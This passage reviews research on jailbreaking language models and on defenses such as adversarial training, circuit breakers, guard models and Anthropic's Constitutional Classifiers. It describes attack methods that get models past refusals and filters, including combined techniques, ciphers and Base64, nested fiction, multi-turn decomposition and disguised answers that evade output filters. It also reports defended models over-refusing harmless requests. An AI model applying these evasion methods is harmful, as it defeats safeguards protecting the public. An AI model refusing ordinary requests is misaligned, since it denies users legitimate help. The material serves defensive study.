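Attackers can combine largely independent choices. Suppose an attacker picks one of 20 framings for a request (such as fiction or an exam question), one of 25 answer formats, and one of 40 languages or encodings. These 85 options give 20 × 25 × 40 = 20,000 combinations, and a fourth choice with ten options would raise that to 200,000. FAR.AI has counted over 100 million attack combinations.

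Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 combinations get past the model's refusals. A developer who trains on 4,000 random combinations, as many attacks as R2D2 used in a whole run, will find about four of the 20 and leave 16. Before the training, an attacker who tries combinations at random needs an average of about 950 tries to find one that works. After it, the average is about 1,180. Training on a fifth of the combinations adds only about a quarter to the attacker's work, because the developer has to find all 20 to stop an attacker who needs only one.

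This calculation is too pessimistic, since it assumes that training on one combination teaches the model nothing about the others. Suppose instead that the model scores each request and refuses when the score is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 5, and each disguise lowers the score by 2. The model still refuses a request with one disguise, which scores 3, or two, which scores 1, but it answers a request with three, which scores −1. A developer who tests the 85 options one at a time will find nothing wrong. Training that raises the score of every harmful request by 2 would make the model refuse all 20,000 combinations, even if none of them appeared in the training data.

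There is evidence that a combination of jailbreak techniques can succeed where each technique fails alone. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming. One technique pushed the model to begin by agreeing, another discouraged the usual wording of refusals, and another encoded the text. On Claude v1.3, these succeeded on 0, 16 and 38 percent of requests, while the combination of all three succeeded on 66 percent. The separate techniques can have succeeded on at most 17 of the 32 requests between them, and the combination succeeded on 21, so at least four requests worked only with the combination. The GPT-4 results don't prove the same, because the rates for the separate techniques (22, 25 and 34 percent) add up to more than the 56 percent for the combination.

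A combination with further constraints on style and format got GPT-4 to answer 94 percent of the requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 81 percent. On 317 requests the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, the rates were 93 and 87 percent. Those rates would pass FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak, although Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the right topic as a success, whatever its quality.

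Researchers are still studying the idea from *Jailbroken*. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually, and reports that they expose requests that safety training fails to cover.

Adversarial training may not protect a model when the same kind of attack appears elsewhere in the prompt. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers against optimized strings placed at the end of the input, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the string came 90 percent of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it.

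### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for such failures. One, which they call *competing objectives*, is that developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these aims conflict. If the prompt gets the model to begin with words of agreement, a refusal becomes an implausible continuation. The training objective OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities and rewards it for still predicting ordinary text, so some pressure against refusing remains even during safety training.

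Two controls support this explanation. When the researchers had GPT-4 begin with a neutral greeting instead of words of agreement, the success rate fell from 22 to 6 percent. When they reversed the instructions about the wording of refusals, it fell from 25 percent to zero. The control prompts were about as unusual as the originals, so strangeness alone cannot explain why the originals worked.

Their other explanation is *mismatched generalization*. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its abilities, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. When requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 3 percent of the time and unclear ones 91 percent of the time, mostly because it could not read the requests. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read them, and it gave harmful answers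 34 percent of the time.

That result is a reason to doubt that larger models will solve the problem without broader safety training. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The same applies to a filter outside the model, which cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

Training a model against one family of attacks can leave it vulnerable to others. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the test failed on it, including one that succeeded on 75 percent of requests to GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other methods worked.

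Both explanations remain hypotheses about commercial models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says that researchers do not yet understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. Developers can narrow the mismatch. OpenAI's o1 used its reasoning to decode a cipher and then refused the request inside, which suggests that a model can sometimes apply its wider abilities to safety. It is less clear how developers could remove the competition between objectives without changing how they train these models from the start.

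### A proof about rare behavior

The conjecture that weakened behavior can always come back has a proof, under certain assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. Each sentence has a behavior score between −1 and +1, and the theorem concerns the expected score of the model's next sentence.

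A prompt s changes the odds between the two sources by Bayes' rule:

new odds of P₋ = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the prompt consists of sentences that P₋ would be likely to write and P₊ would not, each sentence raises the odds of P₋. The proof assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, meaning that after any number of sentences drawn from P₋, the log probability of the next one is on average more than β higher under P₋ than under P₊. After n sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of roughly e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any α above zero, however small.

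The proof also assumes that P₋ has an expected score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the whole model below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is at most about

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making α much smaller adds few sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated that for Llama models and two simple behaviors, log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 18, the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are then enough. If better training made α a million times smaller, eight would be enough.

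The result also extends to other defenses. Sampling n answers and returning the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β sentences to the text an attacker needs, which is less than one sentence for a hundred answers at β = 5. A fixed system prompt requires a larger increase, because the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. The attacker also needs more text in a conversation, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊.

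The researchers used a version of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋, and prompted the ordinary chat model with text it wrote. The chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had predicted. They also found that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that this holds generally, in which case safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. A fivefold increase in β cancels a fivefold increase in log(1/α).

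Splitting the model's distribution into two sources assumes little, because any probability distribution can be divided that way. Constant distinguishability and the requirement that P₋ produce bad output after every prompt are much stronger assumptions. Even where both hold, the theorem proves only that a short prompt exists. The construction draws sentences from P₋, which a real attacker cannot access, and it limits the length of the prompt but not the work of finding it. For example, a twenty-token adversarial suffix is short, but finding one takes a lot of computation.

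The theorem is about the tone of a single sentence, whereas a useful answer about a weapon has to be long, detailed and correct, and a model that has turned hostile may still lack the knowledge to give one. The theorem also does not imply that one prompt works for many requests. It gives a good reason not to expect training to make jailbreaks impossible as long as α stays above zero, but it does not settle whether training can make them too hard to find.

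### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the researchers chose an attack they thought likely to beat it. They used automated attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

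Only two of the twelve defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks. The rest are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. The table gives the best result of the automated attacks on each defense.

| Defense | Approach | Threat | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimized defensive prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
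| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks around trusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repetition of the user's request | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Prompt injection | Above 90% each |
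| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Comparison with a second run | Prompt injection | 95% |

Static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for attacks adapted to it. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so these figures don't depend on a lenient automated grader. On a subset of the defenses, the evolutionary search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human contestants together succeeded every time.

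Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of known attacks fails because the set is too small for a model to learn a general defense from, and real attackers will always produce something outside it. They note that in image classification, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when new attacks are computed during training, and only against the kind of attack used.

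This explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than it fits circuit breakers, which train on harmful answers rather than attacks. The failure of circuit breakers suggests that a model has more than one way of representing a harmful answer, or that an attacker can find requests for which the usual representation never appears.

Neither of the two jailbreak defenses trains a model's weights against attacks that are recomputed as the weights change, so the results provide little direct evidence about R2D2 or training on perturbed embeddings. The closest defense in the group was Data Sentinel, a detector fine-tuned with a min-max objective against adaptive attacks. The attackers bypassed it too, by redefining the task so that the injected instructions looked like part of it.

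The tests also gave attackers advantages they might not have against a hosted chatbot. Nasr and colleagues allowed them large amounts of computing power because they wanted to learn whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The search for prompts that got past the filters could also use the filters' confidence scores, which a provider would normally hide. However, attacks on MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about how the defense worked. An attack that succeeds on every request may also use a different prompt for each, in which case the attacker is reusing a search method rather than a single jailbreak prompt.

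Researchers at Google DeepMind cite these results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that training a model to refuse is not robust enough by itself, so they turn to monitoring its inputs.

### People who attack over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak defenses under conditions closer to ordinary chat. Their experienced red-teamers could not see the model's internals, write its earlier replies or prefill its answers. For each of 240 requests from *HarmBench*, one red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak. If that person got only a partial answer, a second started over without seeing the first attempt. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a supposed success.

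All four defenses build on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two use circuit breakers, including Cygnet, a commercial system. Another uses latent adversarial training, and the fourth, DeRTa, trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. The researchers excluded defenses trained against one particular attack, such as R2D2.

| | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DeRTa | Cygnet |
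|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, human attackers (%) | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Requests answered, any of six automated attacks (%) | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | Not tested |
| Average time of a successful human attack (minutes) | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet, but its developers had reported a success rate of zero for the ones they tried. The reported rates for human attacks probably somewhat underestimate how often they succeeded, because a jailbreak counted only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and then an automated grader all judged it successful. The grader rejected about one in ten of the jailbreaks that people had approved.

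Latent adversarial training is the most relevant method here because it searches for new perturbations during training. It held the combined success rate of six automated attacks to 10 percent, but human attackers succeeded on three requests out of four. Its perturbations were a fairly good substitute for single-turn prompts written by machines, but a much worse one for conversations.

More than 91 percent of the successful attacks used more than one turn. Some began with individually harmless questions that added up to a harmful request only over the whole conversation. Training on single prompts gives a model little practice with such sequences. However, none of the automated attacks used more than one turn, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of a human attacker. The red-teamers could also vary how random the model's answers were.

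These attackers wrote a new conversation for each request, so their 75 percent success rate does not mean that they had a universal jailbreak. They did reuse tactics, such as hiding the harmful content among harmless text, which worked against all four defenses. A skilled person with a few such tactics can get much of what a universal jailbreak would provide, but cannot simply pass that ability on to someone else.

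Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. If the removal were complete, α would be zero and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues would no longer apply. Li and colleagues applied the RMU method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with 43 biosecurity questions. In 240 hours, the red-teamers recovered answers to eleven more questions than six automated attacks combined. Their success rate was still lower than against any of the refusal defenses, perhaps because the red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity.

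### Refusals of harmless requests

A developer could respond by training the model to refuse requests in more framings, formats and languages. But nearly all of these have ordinary uses, and the model may learn to refuse requests because of their form as well as their content. R2D2, for example, refused commands but answered polite questions. Claude v1.3 similarly refused even a harmless control request when Wei and colleagues placed it inside a role-play attack.

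Li and colleagues asked their red-teamers what the defended models were like to use. One reported that the model with circuit breakers could produce gibberish when asked a general question about what doctors do, because the answer was bound to mention disease. Another said that Cygnet refused to discuss simple, harmless things. A third compared all the defended models and wrote that "as a user, I wouldn't want to use any of them".

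These remarks come from an optional survey of people who regularly provoked refusals, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would be refused. In the original circuit breakers paper, models lost almost no performance on standard capability tests. But those tests contain few harmless questions close to a forbidden subject, which are the ones a model wrongly refuses when its refusals become broader.

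The trade-off also limits how strongly a developer can prioritize refusal over competing objectives. Making refusal outweigh every other aim would remove the conflict, but the model would then refuse whenever there was the slightest doubt about a request. In the example above, training that raises the refusal score of every harmful request from 5 to 7 helps only if harmless requests stay below zero, and a chemistry student's question may start just below zero.

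### Protection that extends beyond the training attacks

The case against adversarial training would be stronger if resistance never spread beyond the attacks in the training set, but it does spread. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, supply the theory and experiments behind the finding that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones. Their theoretical result concerns a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, where an attacker may alter the last M examples. They prove an upper bound on the model's error of the order

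d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the dimension of the data, N is the number of unaltered examples, and M_train and M_test are the lengths of the attack in training and in testing. Only the last term depends on the attack. It stays constant if M_train grows with the square root of M_test, so doubling the training length is enough to cover attacks four times as long.

Real language models followed the pattern fairly closely. Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against the 2023 suffix search, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train), and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens (M_test). For that attack, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30 percent in every suffix experiment, even against 120-token suffixes.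 This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

The training nearly eliminated two of four other suffix attacks on most models. For the other two, the relation with length held on only some models. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that developers may need to train on several attacks.

They also tried two attacks without suffixes. The table gives the success rates in percent.

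| Attack and model | No adversarial training | Training on 20 tokens | Training on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 |

Training on optimized suffixes completely stopped DeepInception, a very different attack that hides a request inside nested fiction. This suggests that a model learns more than how to recognize the kinds of attack it has seen. But PAIR, which adapts to the target model instead of using a fixed template as DeepInception does, still succeeded on a quarter to a half of requests, and training on longer suffixes did not reduce its success further. The square-root law therefore describes how protection grows within one family of attacks, not across different families.

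The trained models also became less useful. Their answers beat those of an older OpenAI model less often than before training, though still about half the time or more.

### The cost of attack and defense

Even imperfect training can be worthwhile if it makes attacks require enough compute. Howe and colleagues measured this for classifiers built on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (up to 14 billion). In each round of training, they computed 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent.

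Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On a spam-detection task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation of the model's original training at first succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of the original training's computation, only as much as ten such attacks, the same attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

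The attack still took little compute in absolute terms. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth of the original training compute is roughly 2 × 10^16 operations, which an A100 could finish in a little over a minute at its theoretical top speed and in several minutes in practice.

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below one for every model size, so the attacker gains an advantage when both sides double their computation. If the slope were one half, for example, a developer would have to use four times as much computation to double the amount the attacker needs.

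The curves moved in the defender's favor as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. This is a long extrapolation, since today's leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. Most of the tasks were also binary classification, the attackers could see the gradients, and their attacks were mostly of the kind used in training. When the attack or its position was new, the slope became worse for the defender. However, training on perturbed embeddings or activations might give the defender more protection for the same computation than training on the optimized suffixes used in the experiment.

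Measuring the effort per attack also understates the problem of universal jailbreaks. Howe and colleagues computed a separate attack for every example, so their attacker had to repeat the work each time. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak only has to search once. If the search takes 200 hours and 1,000 people use the result, that is 12 minutes of work per person. Adversarial training that made the search ten times as long would raise this to two hours, which would deter a casual user but probably not someone with a serious plan. The developer can reduce the number of people who benefit by promptly training on the jailbreak, but has to notice it first.

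## Filters on the prompt and on the answer

A filter, usually a language model itself, can stop a harmful request when the main model's training has failed.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user hides a question about a nerve agent inside a short story. An input classifier first scores the prompt, and the service refuses if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the main model begins to write, and an output classifier scores the text so far after every token. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores run 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.74, the service stops the answer at the fourth token.

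*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming filter from Alibaba that receives the prompt at the same time as the main model. It labels the prompt, and then each token of the answer, as safe, unsafe or controversial, and other software decides whether to interrupt. Most open filters at the time judged only complete answers, so a service that used one had to delay the answer or show it unchecked.

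When a filter scores an answer as it streams, a single score above the threshold ends the answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the same rule to evaluate streaming filters, counting a text as unsafe if the filter triggers anywhere in it. Long harmless answers therefore give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm than short ones.

The filter can also trigger too late, after the user has read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. For each answer that the output classifier blocked, they kept only the text up to the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, and used a language model to classify that text as harmful or not. The model classified the text as harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of the 10,000 answers.

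A filter also depends on the software that acts on its flags. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company found that its software had been sending participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Why a filter is easier to harden than the model

Many jailbreaks exploit conflicts between a chatbot's objectives, but a filter's only task is to produce a score. A prompt that pushes the chatbot to begin its answer by agreeing creates no similar conflict in the filter that would lower the score.

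A filter's narrow task also makes it safer to retrain than a chatbot. Training a chatbot too heavily to refuse may make it worse at its other tasks, because the same weights handle all of them. A filter that becomes too strict blocks more harmless requests, but the developer can measure this and adjust the threshold. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks and found that the resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

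*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes external guardrails as a modular layer. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer can replace the filter without having to check whether the chatbot has become worse at mathematics or conversation.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu et al., 2026) automates such updates. Its input filter compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks. When the input filter misses an attack but the output filter catches the answer, the system adds the prompt to the library. The library started empty, and the input filter's detection rate rose from 3.3 to 80 percent after about 90 attack prompts. Detection improved fastest for attacks built on fixed templates and was much worse for PAIR, which rewrites each request differently. Such updates are therefore most useful against jailbreaks that people copy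 and share, which include many universal ones.

A filter is a trained model, and its training data may not cover an attack. Two open filters have also sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports this behavior in 13.6 percent of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1 percent from IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Both filters write their verdicts as text, and Young suspects that the behavior comes from their original training as assistants. A filter that can output only a number cannot answer a prompt, though it can still misclassify one.

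### Disguised answers and the jailbreak tax

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals can still fail at the output filter, because a plainly written harmful answer is easy to recognize. The attacker then has to get the model to disguise the answer, for example by writing it in code or replacing the names of chemicals. This second task may make the model's answer worse.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy jailbreaks cost. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as

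JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Refusals don't count towards the tax, which therefore measures only the quality of the answers.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent. PAIR's tax reached 91 percent on grade-school mathematics with the 70-billion-parameter model, cutting accuracy from the usual 93.9 percent to about 8 percent of the problems the model answered. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, had little effect on accuracy. How often a jailbreak worked did not predict its tax.

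They also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refused most mathematics problems that had been reworded to mention bombs or drugs. When jailbreaks got it to answer, its accuracy was up to 26 percent lower than on the same problems reworded to mention unicorns and magic potions. Since the unicorn problems were also oddly worded, odd wording alone did not cause the loss.

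These attacks had to overcome only refusals, so the experiment doesn't measure the extra burden of hiding an answer from an output filter. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five Claude models and five sets of harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards.

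Nikolić and colleagues had found no benefit from larger models, even at 405 billion parameters, but Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost much less accuracy. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with its maximum amount of reasoning. Weaker models often failed to decode the question, whereas stronger ones could decode it and still solve the problem. Across all models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, the average loss was 40 percent, so disguise may still hurt performance on extended work.

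The researchers tried ten phrasings of each question and counted the best result. A real attacker without an answer key would not know which phrasing had worked best, so jailbreaking probably reduces accuracy somewhat more in practice than the researchers measured.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks failed against the filters Anthropic was using by then. Some complex ciphers got past them on 52 to 92 percent of harmful biology prompts, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Text found by an automated search and placed before the request got past the filters on 92 to 100 percent of prompts and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers who argue that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable. An output filter still forces most attackers to do more work, but the answers they get may be nearly as good as the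 model's ordinary ones.

### General-purpose guard models

Several companies publish filters that anyone can download and use to check a chatbot's prompts and answers. The best known are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which are language models fine-tuned to recognize many kinds of harm, from violence to fraud. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It has two versions, one of which is the streaming version described above. The other reads a complete prompt or answer and writes a safety label and a category of harm. For answers, it also writes whether the chatbot refused.

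Young tested ten such models in November 2025 on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new prompts were harmful requests presented as business, research or security work. The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the models. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the model classified correctly.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
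|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |

Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent, but also the largest drop, 57.2 percentage points. Young suggests that the filters may have learned the style of public test prompts or been trained on the prompts themselves, but the experiment cannot prove either.

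The drops in the table are partly due to the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. Young's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that allows nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on a set with few of them. This explains most of the 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which flagged roughly a fifth to a quarter of harmful prompts in both sets. It does not explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, which flagged about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the harmful new ones.

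A guard model whose accuracy falls little on new prompts is still of little use if it does badly on both old and new ones. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by the size of this drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points, but it flagged only half of all harmful prompts and blocked a third of harmless ones.

The hardest new prompts used corporate language, and the ten models together misclassified 96.8 percent of them. However, some of the labels treated as correct are debatable. One of Young's new attack prompts is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good filter might reasonably allow. There were also few new prompts, all of them single messages in English.

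Islam and colleagues found evidence of coverage gaps that doesn't depend on how hard new prompts are, because they compared copies of the same filter trained on different datasets but tested on the same one, ToxicChat. They measured the F1 score for harmful prompts, which is high only when a filter finds most of them and raises few false alarms. LEG, an earlier filter, scored 78.58 when trained on ToxicChat, but 69.98 and 61.67 when trained on two other collections of safety data.

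The ARBITER filter writes out the best arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe, then decides between them. It beat filters trained on the same data in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. But it scored 82.30 on ToxicChat when trained on that dataset, and only 71.81 and 67.98 when trained on the others. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce the drop in performance on unfamiliar datasets without eliminating it, and writing the arguments takes extra time and computation.

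Disguising a request sometimes makes it easier for a filter to catch. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that some guard models, including Llama Guard 3, flagged harmful prompts more often after jailbreak methods such as ciphers had changed them, probably because the disguise itself looked suspicious. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught every attack encoded in Base64 but only 49 percent of those using a well-known role-play template. OpenAI's moderation service caught none of the Base64 attacks and 55 percent of the role-play ones. An attacker who doesn't know which filter a service uses therefore cannot easily tell which disguise will work.

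### What the answer filter adds

If a filter misses a harmful prompt, it may still catch the harmful answer. To measure how often this happens, Chang and colleagues attacked ChatGLM3-6B, an old open model with weak safety training, and kept only the jailbreaks that produced an unsafe answer. They then counted how many of these each defense caught from the prompt, and how many of the rest it caught from the answer.

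| Defense | Prompts missed | Answers caught after a missed prompt | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Checking the answer as well as the prompt raised the total caught by only 1.7 percentage points for OpenAI Moderation, 5.6 for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2 for GuardrailAgent. If prompt and answer filters failed independently, the gains would be much larger. Llama Guard 4, if it were equally good at both tasks, would catch 59.2 percent of the prompts and then 59.2 percent of the answers to the rest, for a total of 83 percent. But the same model judges both, so if it fails to recognize one kind of harm in the prompt, it can also miss it in the answer.

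The measurement is weak evidence of how much protection filters would add to a modern chatbot, which would refuse many of these prompts itself. The filters were also general-purpose, and an output filter trained carefully for one dangerous subject might add much more.

GuardrailAgent was slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer. It also blocked 1.6 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 2.2 percent for OpenAI Moderation and 0.1 percent for Llama Guard 4.

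### How Constitutional Classifiers are trained

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 protect against only a few kinds of catastrophic misuse. Their training begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what to block and what to allow. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading suppliers' checks on buyers.

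The allowed categories cover harmless chemistry, such as school experiments and the chemistry of cooking; harmless requests on other subjects, such as gardening or writing a product pitch; and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a fake ID. Other safeguards handle these harmful requests so that the chemical weapons classifiers can learn one narrow boundary well.

Sharma and colleagues then generated training data from the rules. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write many of the examples, so they used a version of Claude trained to help without refusing. It wrote requests for each category, and both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removed any accidental refusals.

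The researchers then augmented these examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. These changes preserve each example's meaning, so it keeps its label, and the classifier learns that a forbidden question in another language or inside a role-play is still forbidden. To reduce false alarms, they also added a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

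Adding data from the harmless rules to the fixed harmless pool during training improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent. Without harmless examples close to the boundary, a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking it, which lets more real attacks through.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the whole prompt inside a fixed set of instructions. The next token it predicts classifies the prompt as harmful or not harmful. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block attempts to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the hidden message says. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it cannot judge one that makes sense only to someone who knows the cipher.

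The output classifier has to judge unfinished text. It uses a value head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal state after each token into a score between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p(t) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that y is 1 after the first t tokens. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1, …, T of BCE(y, p(t))

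where BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The next-token loss is the ordinary language-modeling loss, which keeps the model from drifting too far while it learns the new task, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum covers every position, the classifier learns to estimate from the opening of an answer whether the whole will be harmful.

The simplest choice for p(t) is the score s(t) at the current token. But a service that has stopped an answer cannot take the decision back, so what counts in use is the highest score so far. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other during training:

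p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max[s(1), …, s(t)]

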